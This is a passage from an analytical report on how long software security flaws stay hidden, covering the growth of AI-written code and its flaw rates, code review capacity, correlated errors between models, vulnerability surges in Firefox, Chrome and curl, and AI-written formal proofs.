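A higher rediscovery rate hurts attackers who stockpile secret flaws, since defenders will find and fix those flaws sooner. It also makes it riskier for honest finders to keep a flaw secret while the maintainers prepare a fix. Google found the EDK II flaw about five months before it was fixed. If the chance that someone else finds a flaw is 6% a year, the chance over five months is about 2.5%. At a hypothetical 30% a year, it is about 14%.

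Not every rediscovery is by an attacker, so these numbers overstate the danger. Attackers may also have weaker tools. Calif had access to restricted models, and the Anthropic model that found the firmware flaw was unreleased. A criminal using an ordinary model might have found neither flaw. This advantage is temporary, though, because a model restricted to a few companies one year may have widely available equivalents the next.

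Shortening the period of secrecy would give developers less time to fix a flaw. PHP's developers spent much of their ten weeks repairing one of the most delicate parts of the language, and the repair was still incomplete. A project with fewer paid staff would have had even more trouble.

Once a fix is public, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, and AI helps them turn it into an attack faster. The fix for the EDK II flaw has been public since October, but many of the affected servers still lack their manufacturers' updates.

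## AI-written code, its volume, its flaws and how it is reviewed

People wrote nearly all of the faulty code described so far. In 2026, AI systems write a large share of new code, and its reviewers often have less time to read each line. Nobody can know yet whether this code contains flaws that will last for decades, because very little of it is more than two years old.

### How much new code AI writes

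At the leading AI companies, AI writes most of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, or accepts into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* attributes that figure to Greg Brockman. Google's share was 25% in October 2024 and has since reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Google says human developers review this code.

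All three companies sell AI coding tools, and small differences in what they count can greatly change the result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average at the time closer to 50% of merged code. The percentage also depends on whether the count includes useful code that is never merged, such as scripts for a single experiment.

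The share is lower in ordinary companies. In early 2026, DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code AI had written, and the average answer was about 30%. The answers are guesses, and a developer who accepts a suggestion and then rewrites half of it may not know how to count that code.

To find AI-written code in public projects, researchers look for marks that many AI tools leave, such as a line in the commit naming the tool as co-author. In August 2026, Amplifying (2026) checked the 600 most recent public pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can accept or reject. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had marked 18% of them, more than all other agents combined. The margin of error is about three percentage points. The true share is probably higher, because developers often combine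 several commits into one when merging, which can remove the mark. But public pull requests include many from hobby projects, so the figure may not be typical of software like OpenSSL.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) covers more important projects, the top 1,000 repositories on GitHub from 2022 to 2025. AI mostly wrote tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical settings. That may have changed, since about 27 times as many pull requests a week carried Claude Code's mark in August 2026 as in December 2025.

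Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024 (cited in Kwa, 2026). Some of the increase may be padding, since AI-written code can be longer than what a person would write for the same job.

### Comparing flaws in real projects

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed AI-written and human-written code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They identified AI-written commits by the marks that coding tools leave. For each line that a commit added, they checked whether a later commit changed or deleted it, and why. They also scanned the changed files before and after each commit with Semgrep, a static analysis tool that looks for risky patterns in code, and OSV-Scanner, which looks for outside packages with known vulnerabilities.

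In this table, 1 means that AI-written and human-written code had the same rate:

| Outcome | AI rate ÷ human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Line later changed or deleted, for any reason | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Line later changed by a bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Line later changed by a security fix | 1.20 | 0.82–1.75 |
| Semgrep security warnings per line | 1.14 | 1.08–1.21 |
| High-severity Semgrep warnings per line | 1.51 | 1.33–1.70 |
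| Known vulnerabilities in packages, per line of package lists | 1.10 | 1.06–1.15 |

Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. The two groups also differed in security fixes, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

A higher rate of bug fixes may mean that developers are finding bugs sooner, rather than that there are more of them. The scanner results avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone noticing a bug later. They suggest that AI-written code is somewhat worse per line, though some of the code counted as human was probably unmarked AI-written code, which would hide part of any difference.

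Other studies found different results. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) repeated such comparisons using many different measures and found no sign that AI-written code needs more defect fixes. But it could easily have missed a difference. For Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, it compared only 31 projects, so it could detect only differences of roughly threefold or more in how long code survives. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that AI pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to introduce a bug, although the gap was statistically significant in only one of four periods. It traced known bugs back to their origins, so a pull request with an undiscovered bug counted as bug-free.

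*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted (undid) 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, a rate about a third lower than for human commits. Developers usually revert a change because something visibly broke, so a low revert rate is good evidence that the code works but doesn't help much in judging whether it contains flaws that could go unnoticed for years.

How people use AI to write code may matter more for security than whether they use it. *SWE-chat* (2026) ran Semgrep on commits from real users of coding agents and counted new security warnings per 1,000 lines. Human-only commits had 0.12, collaborative commits by people and AI had 0.15, and "vibe-coded" commits had 0.47. In vibe coding, people describe what they want, let the AI write it, and typically don't read the result. The comparison could be skewed if people vibe-code different kinds of software,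 such as quick web applications, that trigger more Semgrep warnings.

Newer models may not fix the security flaws in AI-written code on their own. The security company Veracode tested code that more than 100 models wrote for a set of programming tasks. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the share that passed the security check stayed at about 56% for a year. Veracode sells code scanning, and its tasks aren't real projects, where reviewers may catch some of the failures.

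Most of these comparisons have a more basic weakness as evidence about dormant vulnerabilities. Semgrep reports patterns that somebody has already described, and flaws that a free scanner can detect on the day of the commit are among the least likely to stay hidden for twenty years. Conventional static analysis missed Heartbleed, and a scanner would have had little reason to flag Log4j's lookups. The studies are fairly good evidence about careless code but much weaker evidence about subtle errors, where AI could be better or worse than people.

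### What happens to the warnings

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 302,579 AI-written commits in 6,299 GitHub projects in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They ran static analysis before and after each commit and checked whether each new problem was still in the latest version. Of the 484,366 new problems, 89% only made the code harder to maintain, and 22,687 concerned security. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the problems were real. AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. The study did not compare AI-written code with human-written code, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

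About 23% of the problems were still there in the latest version, and their age made little difference:

| Time since introduction | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

Far more of the oldest problems remain than would if every problem had the same chance of removal each month. The most likely explanation is that developers fix most problems within days or weeks and rarely return to the rest. In one project, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude added it. In another, Devin wrote a web request with no time limit in December 2024, so the program could wait forever for a reply, and nobody had corrected it when Liu and colleagues checked. Qu found a similar split among Linux bugs.

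The 23% figure may be too low for code that people use, because Liu and colleagues also scanned side branches, which hold work in progress. If a developer abandoned a branch, its problems would count as gone even though nobody had fixed them.

Some of the security problems were not yet exploitable. In a project called hysteria2, GitHub Copilot wrote a system command in a form that would let attackers add their own commands if outside text ever reached it. The command was fixed text at the time, so no outside text could reach it. A later commit, also made with Copilot's help, replaced it with a safer form. Without that change, the line could have stayed harmless for years until an unrelated change exposed it to outside text, as happened to Bash when web servers began to use it.

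### CVEs traced to AI-written commits

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts actual vulnerabilities instead of warnings. SSLab is a software security laboratory at the university. Its tracker works as follows, according to its Vibe Security Radar methods page:

1. It collects public notices of vulnerabilities, including CVE entries, and looks for the commit that fixed each one.
2. It traces the lines that the fix changed back to the commits that introduced them.
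3. It checks those commits for the marks of 40 AI coding tools.
4. If it finds a mark, a language model examines the fix and the earlier commit and judges whether that commit really caused the vulnerability.

By 24 March 2026 the tracker had scanned 46,831 notices from the previous eleven months and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code. It could trace a fix for only 24% of the notices, or about 11,200, so the 78 were about 0.7% of the notices it could check. More than half of the 78 were high or critical in severity.

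The number was rising quickly, from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, thought the true total might be five to ten times higher, because some tools leave no mark and developers can remove the marks that others leave. Errors in tracing add uncertainty, which AI agents reduce but don't remove, according to *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026).

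Five of the ten most recent entries on the tracker's front page were for flaws in OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. One flaw affected only versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23. Those numbers appear to be release dates, which would mean the flaw was in the latest release for a few days at most. OpenClaw is a new program that was attracting a lot of attention, so it's a poor guide to how long flaws will last in quieter projects.

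### Why there are no old AI-written flaws yet

Suppose AI-written code adds flaws at a steady rate for one year, and people find them at the old rate, which gives a flaw a mean lifetime of 4.1 years. By the end of the year, a flaw from the first day has about a 22% chance of having been found, while one from the last day has almost none. People will have found only about 11% of all the year's flaws, and none of those can be more than a year old.

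The flaws found by then will be about four months old on average. That is well below 4.1 years only because the code is so new. If the true mean lifetime were ten years, people would have found only about 5% of the flaws by the end of the year, and their average age would still be about four months. So nobody can tell from the ages of flaws found in the first year whether the code's flaws last four years on average or ten.

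The share of flaws found would differ, at 11% if lifetimes were short and 5% if they were long, but that difference is useful only if the original number of flaws is known. Finding 100 flaws could mean that there were 900 with short lifetimes or 2,000 with long ones.

The share of CVEs traced to AI is misleading for the same reason. In a project where people find flaws about as fast as programmers add them, about 11% of the flaws found in a given year would come from that year's code. Even if AI had written all the new code, nearly nine out of ten CVEs would still come from older, human-written code. The tracker's 0.7% is therefore weak evidence that AI-written code is safe.

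Real AI-written code is even younger than the code in this example because its volume has grown so fast. Pull requests marked by Claude Code rose from 18,800 a week in December 2025 to 514,000 a week the following August, so most of its code is only months old. The example also assumes that people search for flaws as hard in new code as in old code. They may search harder in young projects like OpenClaw, which would reveal the first flaws sooner but wouldn't show how long the others will last.

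### How closely people read it

Before AI, writing code and reviewing it both took human time, so one person could not easily write more than another could review. Xia and Miller point out that with AI, human time no longer limits how much code a team can write, but it still limits how much the team can review. If a team merges eight times as much code and spends the same hours reviewing it, each line gets an eighth of the time. Members who write less by hand can spend more hours on review, but someone who used to spend a quarter of the week on it can't spend eight times as long.

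Liu and colleagues give the extreme example of an experimental compiler, published by Anthropic, to which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines in 3,957 commits within a few weeks. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour, a fairly normal pace for careful work, would need about 2,500 hours to read them all, which is more than a year of full-time work.

Many small changes are easier to review than one large one, but studies disagree on whether commits involving AI are larger or smaller than human ones. In a small sample from *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, commits by the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for commits by people in the same projects. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI were smaller than comparable human ones but needed more changes afterwards.

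Projects merge some changes without any review. Xia and Miller found that in projects that merged more pull requests unreviewed, later commits changed or deleted AI-written lines more often relative to human-written ones. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed pull requests was associated with about a 6% higher rate. The result was only just statistically significant, and together, all the project characteristics they examined explained just 6% of the variation between projects. *AI Code in the Wild* similarly found that defects introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files where review was shallow.

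AI can also remove one of the code's readers, its author. Heartbleed's commit recorded only two readers, and one was the author. Writing code by hand forces an author to think about each line at least briefly, but a person who submits AI-written code may not have read it. The reviewer is then the first person to read it, and can't ask the author why a line is there or what happens if a length is wrong. No reliable figures exist for how often this happens, although Zhao, in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, treats not reading the code as the whole point of vibe coding. He recommends reviewing AI-written code like a junior developer's work, especially where it handles outside input or logins.

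Major projects have mostly dealt with this by making the submitter responsible. Linux accepts code written with AI, but its guidelines require a person to review it, check its licensing and sign it off. AI tools may not sign off code themselves, and the submitter should add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool. LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler software, tells contributors to read AI-written code before submitting it and be able to answer questions about it. QEMU, one of the eleven projects in the study of flaw lifetimes, instead banned AI-generated code in 2025, mainly because its copyright status was unclear.

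Rules that require contributors to label AI-written code depend on honesty, since a maintainer often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a patch. The rules make it clear who is to blame for a flaw, which may encourage people to read the code more carefully, but they don't give anyone more time to do so. Asking the submitter how the code handles bad input is probably a better test than the label, although the submitter can have an AI write the answer.

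In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, human developers made 87.7% of the commits that modified AI-written code, but Xia and Miller, who counted lines instead of commits, found that AI made nearly half of the changes. Each human edit is a chance to notice a flaw, but apparently not a very good one, since developers often changed the faulty files that Iannone and colleagues studied before anyone fixed them.

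### When one model checks another

Many teams now also have an AI review the code, which solves the shortage of time. Whether the reviewing model finds flaws that the model that wrote the code missed depends partly on how similar the two are.

When the models in *Broken by Default* checked 89 pieces of their own vulnerable code, they missed 19. If a second model had the same success rate but made its mistakes independently, it would catch about 15 of those 19 and miss 4. If it made the same mistakes as the first, it would miss all 19, and the faulty code would pass both reviews.

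Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, three of them wrong, chance alone would give 33%. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Earlier in 2025, Goel and colleagues had reported that models' mistakes were growing more alike as the models improved, using a measure that also accounts for each model's confidence.

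The trend towards similar errors arises partly because accurate models already get the easy questions right. The questions they still miss tend to be hard or misleading, and people might well choose the same wrong answers. Whatever the reason, if the best models all miss the same difficult flaws, using two of them to review code helps less than their individual scores suggest.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured something similar in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the standard formula for averaging correlated estimates, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about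 2.1. The exact numbers don't apply to code review, because predicting events is quite different from reading code and one of the models, GPT-4o, is now old.

The results of AI searches are more encouraging. Different systems kept finding different flaws in FFmpeg, which would not happen if they all missed the same ones. Those systems also differed in their instructions, tools and choice of files, and such differences may help as much as using a different model. A team that uses the same model to write and review code could at least give the reviewer a different task, such as trying to break the program.

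A model that can write secure code may also still write vulnerable code when the code around it is insecure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) tested coding agents on 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The surrounding code was secure in one version of each task and insecure in the other. Agents wrote vulnerable code more often in the insecure version, with an average gap of 35.4%. The gap was only 3.4% in a second experiment, in which agents added web applications to projects that already contained others.

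When asked to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. In 69.9% of cases they also recognised the vulnerability they had just introduced. The human reviewers similarly found far more flaws once someone mentioned security. But telling the agents to be careful reduced the copying without stopping it, so a separate check after the code is written is probably worth the extra effort.

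### The same flaw in many projects

If a thousand programmers ask the same model to write a password-reset page, it may repeat one mistake several hundred times, whereas programmers writing their own would make many different mistakes. *AI Code in the Wild* found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects and suggests that the programmers got it from the same models. Before AI, programmers also repeated each other's flaws by copying faulty examples from textbooks and programming forums, although they had to find those examples first.

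Repetition also makes a flaw easier to discover. Suppose 1,000 projects contain the same flaw, and each copy has a 1% chance per year of being found. If only one project had the flaw, it would go unnoticed for 100 years on average. With 1,000 copies and independent chances, somebody will find the first one after about five weeks on average. Once people recognise the pattern, they can search other code for it, as Coverity's engineers did after Heartbleed and Bergmann did after PHP2Shell. The model's developer can also train the next version not to make the mistake.

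The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the first finder realises the flaw is common. A developer who fixes a bug in one small project usually has no reason to suspect that a thousand others have it. Attackers can run the same search. Zhao warns that someone who finds a pattern in one AI-written project "can scan for it across thousands of repositories".

A flaw repeated across AI-written code is harder for defenders to fix than a flaw in a shared library. When Log4j had a flaw, its developers could publish one corrected version, and a company could search its systems for the library by name. Copies of AI-written code have no common name or version number, and they may differ slightly in every project. Somebody has to find each copy and persuade the project's maintainer, if it still has one, to fix it.

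## How AI writing and AI search change the number and lifetime of hidden flaws

AI-written code adds new flaws to software, and AI search helps people remove them. The number of hidden flaws at any time depends on how many are added each year and how long each one stays hidden.

### New flaws times average lifetime

Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year to a large collection of software, and a flaw lasts 4.1 years on average, the figure that Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated for eleven projects. If both numbers stay the same for long enough, people will end up finding 100 flaws a year too, and the number of hidden flaws will level off at:

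hidden flaws = new flaws per year × average lifetime in years

This comes to about 411, using the unrounded mean of 4.11 years. The rule, called Little's law, also applies to hotels. If 100 guests arrive each day and stay four nights on average, the hotel has about 400 guests, even if some leave after one night and others stay a month.

If AI helps people write so much code that 500 flaws arrive each year, and the search for them stays the same, the number of hidden flaws climbs towards 2,055. It reaches about 1,430 after four years. To bring it back to 411, people would have to cut the average lifetime of a flaw to about ten months.

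The amount of code written probably affects the number of hidden flaws more than the quality of each line does. Studies disagree about whether AI-written code has more flaws per line than human code, and the larger differences they report are around 50%. Anthropic says its contributors merge eight times as much code as they used to. If code volume grew eightfold and the rate of flaws per line stayed the same, the average lifetime of a flaw would have to fall to six months, an eighth of what it was, to keep the number of hidden flaws constant.

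### A surge of reports while the number falls

Better search makes software look worse while it is getting better, because people find more flaws even as fewer remain hidden. Suppose the discovery rate rises from 0.24 to 1 a year and programmers still add 100 flaws a year. In the first year, people find 260 of the 411 old flaws (63%) and 37 of the new ones. The total of 297 is about three times the usual number, and the number of hidden flaws falls from 411 to 214.

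The table compares this with a case where the search improves by the same amount but programmers also add 500 flaws a year:

| | Found, 100 new a year | Still hidden | Found, 500 new a year | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 411 | 100 | 411 |
| Year 1 | 297 | 214 | 444 | 467 |
| Year 2 | 172 | 142 | 479 | 488 |
| Year 3 | 127 | 115 | 492 | 496 |

Reports surge in the first year in both cases, although the number of hidden flaws halves in one and grows in the other. The record number of CVEs in 2026 therefore doesn't show whether software is becoming safer. Reports in later years are more informative because they drop quickly if the number of hidden flaws is shrinking and stay high if it isn't.

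### What the ages of the finds suggest

The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If so, the flaws people find are a random sample of the hidden ones, and their average age should fall as the search improves. With 100 new flaws a year, the average age starts at 4.1 years, drops to 3.7 after one year and 2.8 after two, and keeps falling toward one year. At the start, only about one in 40 of the flaws found should be more than 15 years old, and that share should shrink later.

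The flaws found in 2026 seem to be older than that. Carlini and colleagues write that many of the vulnerabilities Claude Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old. In March, the curl developer Daniel Stenberg announced a flaw that had been in curl for 24.97 years, a record for the project. AISLE (2026) reported an even older one in June.

Single cases can mislead, because a search that finds enough flaws will find some old ones. In July, SecurityWeek ran the headline *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. Chromium's flaws last 2.1 years on average, so about one in 500 should survive for 13 years. Google had fixed more than 1,800 Chrome flaws that year, so finding three or four that old would not be unusual.

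Average ages are better evidence, and curl's developers record the age of every vulnerability. In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Stenberg proposed using these ages to test whether tools can find nearly every flaw. If they can, they should soon be finding only newly added flaws, and the average age should fall sharply. By April it had not started to fall; it was about eight years in both July 2025 and March 2026. But it was early to expect a change, since even in the example above the average falls by only a tenth in the first year.

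The old finds are easier to explain if some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose programmers add another 20 flaws a year that the old methods have only a 1% chance of finding in any year. After 20 years, about 363 of these remain hidden, nearly as many as the 411 easier ones. People find only three or four of them a year, so hardly anyone knows they exist. If a new search method then finds both kinds equally well, the average age of the flaws it finds rises to nearly seven years, and about one in eight is over 15 years old.

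This fits what happened in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, where the old flaws could be triggered only by a number that neither users nor fuzzers were likely to try. People may still be able to understand a flaw that is hard to find. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an April 2026 post from the makers of Firefox, reports that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw that AI had found. But such researchers are scarce and work slowly, so one was unlikely to examine a given piece of code in a given year.

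### Whether the supply runs out

Mozilla is the most optimistic of the organisations that have used these models on their own code. It argues that attackers have had the advantage until now because they need only one flaw and can spend months of skilled work finding it, while defenders have to find them all. If machines can find everything that people can, this advantage shrinks, because defenders can find the same flaws with little work. Firefox is complex, but its developers built it in separate parts so that people could reason about it. Mozilla therefore does not expect an endless series of strange new flaws. It concludes that "the defects are finite" and that developers will be able to find them all.

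Carlini and colleagues are more cautious, though they also expect defenders to gain in the end. They point to fuzzers, which now mostly help defenders despite early fears that they would help attackers. They expect developers to use models to fix bugs before new code ships, which would reduce the number of new flaws as well as the lifetime of old ones. They warn that the transition may be "tumultuous", and that attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. Anthropic has an interest in this forecast because it sells the models, but fuzzing is a real precedent for it.

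Any program has a finite number of flaws, but the number falls only if developers remove flaws faster than they add them. Mozilla's observation that AI found no flaws that humans couldn't have found covers only what AI has found so far. In a footnote, Mozilla warns that if AI writes more of the code, programs may outgrow human understanding and their bugs may become more complex, perhaps faster than the search for them improves.

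The opposing view is that flaws are so dense that removing a few hundred makes little difference. If developers fix 300 flaws, an attacker has far fewer left to find in a program that had 400, but only slightly fewer in one that had 40,000.

Rescorla gave this view its best-known statistical support in 2005. He found no significant decline in discoveries of flaws as Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0 aged. He then grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in a release, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline in discoveries only for those from 1999.

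Rescorla concluded that if flaws are dense, it is hard to show that finding and publishing them does any good, because others will rarely rediscover a given flaw, and publishing it exposes everyone who is slow to patch.

His data are thin, however, with 39 flaws for FreeBSD and 51 for Red Hat. The trend pointed downwards in three of the four programs, but not strongly enough to rule out chance. Ozment replied with evidence of depletion in OpenBSD in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. His larger study with Schechter found that the depletion began later and was slower than he had first thought.

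The old data are not enough to settle this question for 2026, because they record only what people found at human speed. If human researchers would need fifty years to find all the flaws, five years of their work would barely reduce the number. Much faster search is a better test, and several projects have now undergone it for some months.

### Firefox, Chrome and curl in 2026

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox during 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to Techzine. A first evaluation of Mythos Preview found 271 of these. If 25 flaws were fixed a month and each lasted an average of 3.7 years, the older estimate for Firefox, about 1,100 would have been hidden at any one time. The April fixes would be nearly 40% of that total. Either AI search uncovered a very large share of Firefox's flaws within a few months, or Firefox had many more than 1,100.

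Chrome's numbers support the second explanation. According to SecurityWeek, Google fixed 1,072 security flaws in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Those 23 versions came out about four weeks apart, so the earlier pace was at most about 610 fixes a year. Multiplying that pace by the average lifetime of a flaw in Chromium, 2.1 years, gives an estimate of at most about 1,300 hidden flaws.

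Google has since fixed far more than that, with more than 1,800 fixes by the end of July and another 1,017 in four updates in October and November. If new code added flaws at the old pace, it would account for only about 500 of the total. That leaves some 2,300 older flaws, nearly twice the predicted number, and Google is still finding more. Some of these may be minor problems that nobody would have reported before, and AI-written code may have added new flaws faster than usual. Even so, the old lifetime figures seem to have left out a large group of flaws that people hardly ever found.

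The number of security fixes per Chrome update may be starting to decline. Over the four autumn updates, it rose from 247 (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome 155 Update Patches 247 Vulnerabilities*) to 353 (Arghire, 2026, *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes*), then fell to 213 in November (News Wire, 2026, *Chrome 157 fixes 213 security flaws, with AI help on 21*) and then to 204 (Arntz, 2026, *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help*). Doug Turner, Chrome's director of engineering, also sees signs that discoveries in mature products drop off once developers have fixed most of what AI can find.

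Four numbers are too few to show a trend, particularly as Google also releases smaller updates in between. The numbers are also counts of fixes, not of flaws found for a given amount of searching. If Google's engineers searched half as hard in November as in October, the number would fall even if the supply of hidden flaws stayed the same. A proper test would run the same model on the same code with the same budget every few months and count the new flaws. No project seems to have published such a test.

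The number of confirmed vulnerabilities in curl shows no sign of declining. Stenberg counted 81 in 2026 by mid-November. As of mid-2025, the record for a whole year was 24, set in 2016. A June release fixed 18, then a record for a single release. The next release fixed nine, but the team had refused all vulnerability reports during July to rest. The October release fixed 22, and by mid-November another 18 were pending for the next release.

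The finds may be getting more trivial. At the end of October, curl joined a scanning service that Anthropic runs for important open-source projects, and a few days later it received 45 reports of vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what happened to them:

- The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- They classed 36 as ordinary bugs.
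- Three were not bugs.
- One was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Ordinary bugs made up 80% of these reports, compared with about 43% of the reports curl received earlier in the year. The difference is partly because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

A search that finds few vulnerabilities may have reached the limits of the tool, so curl may still contain more than minor flaws. In May, a search with Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl. AISLE credits the announcement with setting off the wave of research that led to the record release in June. *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that in the autumn Anthropic found a flaw that curl's developers rated high. It was only the third with that rating since 2021.

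Both sides of the dispute could be partly right about curl. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that curl's options can be combined in an almost infinite number of ways, and that AI models keep reporting strange combinations no real program would use. Such reports may never run out, but serious flaws are much rarer, and developers could plausibly fix most of them.

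### When fixing is the bottleneck

Users are protected from a flaw only once they have the fix. AI has greatly sped up finding flaws, but it has helped less with the later steps listed in Google's *chrome stronger with every update*, from assessing the bug to restarting the browser.

Suppose again that programmers add 100 flaws a year and the discovery rate rises to 1, but the maintainers can fix only 150 flaws a year. At the end of the first year, people have found 297 flaws and fixed 150. The other 147 are known but unfixed, and 214 are still hidden, so the code contains 361 flaws, compared with 214 if the maintainers could fix every flaw as it was found.

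From then on the total falls by 50 a year, because 100 new flaws appear and maintainers fix 150. Clearing the backlog takes more than six years, and better search doesn't shorten this. If AI-written code raises the number of new flaws to 500 a year while maintainers still fix 150, the total grows by 350 a year, however good the search is. Known but unfixed flaws may also be more dangerous than hidden ones, because anyone with a similar search tool can find them too.

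Projects vary in how quickly they deal with reported flaws. curl's small team had dealt with about three-quarters of the genuine problems in Anthropic's 45 reports within two weeks. Across all projects, only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported had a known patch by early November. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess, while the fix itself is usually quick. AI tools often suggest a patch, but in the scan of curl a person usually had to write the fix.

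Since 26 October, curl has handled reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders can help. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them, but says the maintainers had no better way to cope. He did not expect the workload to ease for several months.

Some copies of a program have no obvious owner. Stenberg (2026) describes a meeting with a large US power infrastructure company that wanted help updating an old, vulnerable copy of curl's library on its Windows computers. He couldn't help, because thousands of Windows programs install their own copy, and only the maker of the program that installed this one could safely replace it. curl's maintainers had fixed the flaws in their own code long before, but this copy never received the fixes. If the program's maker has gone out of business, the flaws remain for as long as the computer is in use.

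Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw in the code they are working on but forget to fix it in the version people use. Large projects usually keep a main branch for new work and one or more released versions, and a maintainer has to copy each security fix from the main branch to the released versions. The security researcher Roi Nisimi calls the missing copies "backport gaps". In the podcast interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he says his automated search for them has produced thousands of results. Small teams often copy fixes by hand, or set up an automatic system and then don't use it.

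Nisimi works for a security company, and he did not say how many of the thousands he had confirmed. But the problem he describes is serious even if most are false alarms. Many of the fixes he found refer openly to a security notice, so an attacker can read on the main branch what is wrong with the released version. The code lifetime, as usually defined, ended with the fix, although users are still exposed.

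Anil Madhavapeddy argues that such delays are more harmful now that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack (summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026).

### Fewer new flaws, and proofs for 123 libraries

Since repair is slow, it helps to stop flaws before they reach users. Google runs daily AI checks on changes to Chrome. In May 2026, the checks blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities before release, one of them critical, according to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*. Stopping that many in a month is significant because Google had fixed an average of fewer than 47 flaws per version in the 23 versions before the surge.

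A more ambitious approach is to prove that code lacks a certain kind of flaw. In formal verification, someone precisely states a property, such as that a program never reads outside its own memory, and writes a mathematical proof that the code has it. A small, trusted program then checks every step of the proof. The proof covers every input included in the stated property, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tries. OpenSSL's heartbeat code could read past the end of a message, so an attempt to prove that it never did would have failed and probably exposed Heartbleed.

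The difficulty with formal verification has always been the labour. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude sometimes had to patch bugs before the proof would succeed. These patches remove existing flaws. If developers repeat the proof after each change, it also keeps out new flaws of the same kind, whether a person or an AI writes the code.

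The proofs cover less than "verified" might suggest. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error. It applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, so it doesn't cover race conditions, and it covers only inputs up to a set size. FFmpeg's 16-year-old flaw appeared only in a frame with 65,536 slices, so a correct proof limited to smaller frames would have missed it.

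A proof also covers only the property that somebody chose to state. Log4j could have been proved never to misuse memory and still have contained Log4Shell, because the library did what its developers had designed it to do. The share of flaws that memory proofs could prevent varies widely between programs. Arghire counted 288 memory errors among the 353 fixes in the Chrome update, about four in five. Stenberg estimates that a language that prevents memory errors would have avoided 14 of the 81 curl vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026. If a memory proof prevented the same 14, the other 67 would remain.

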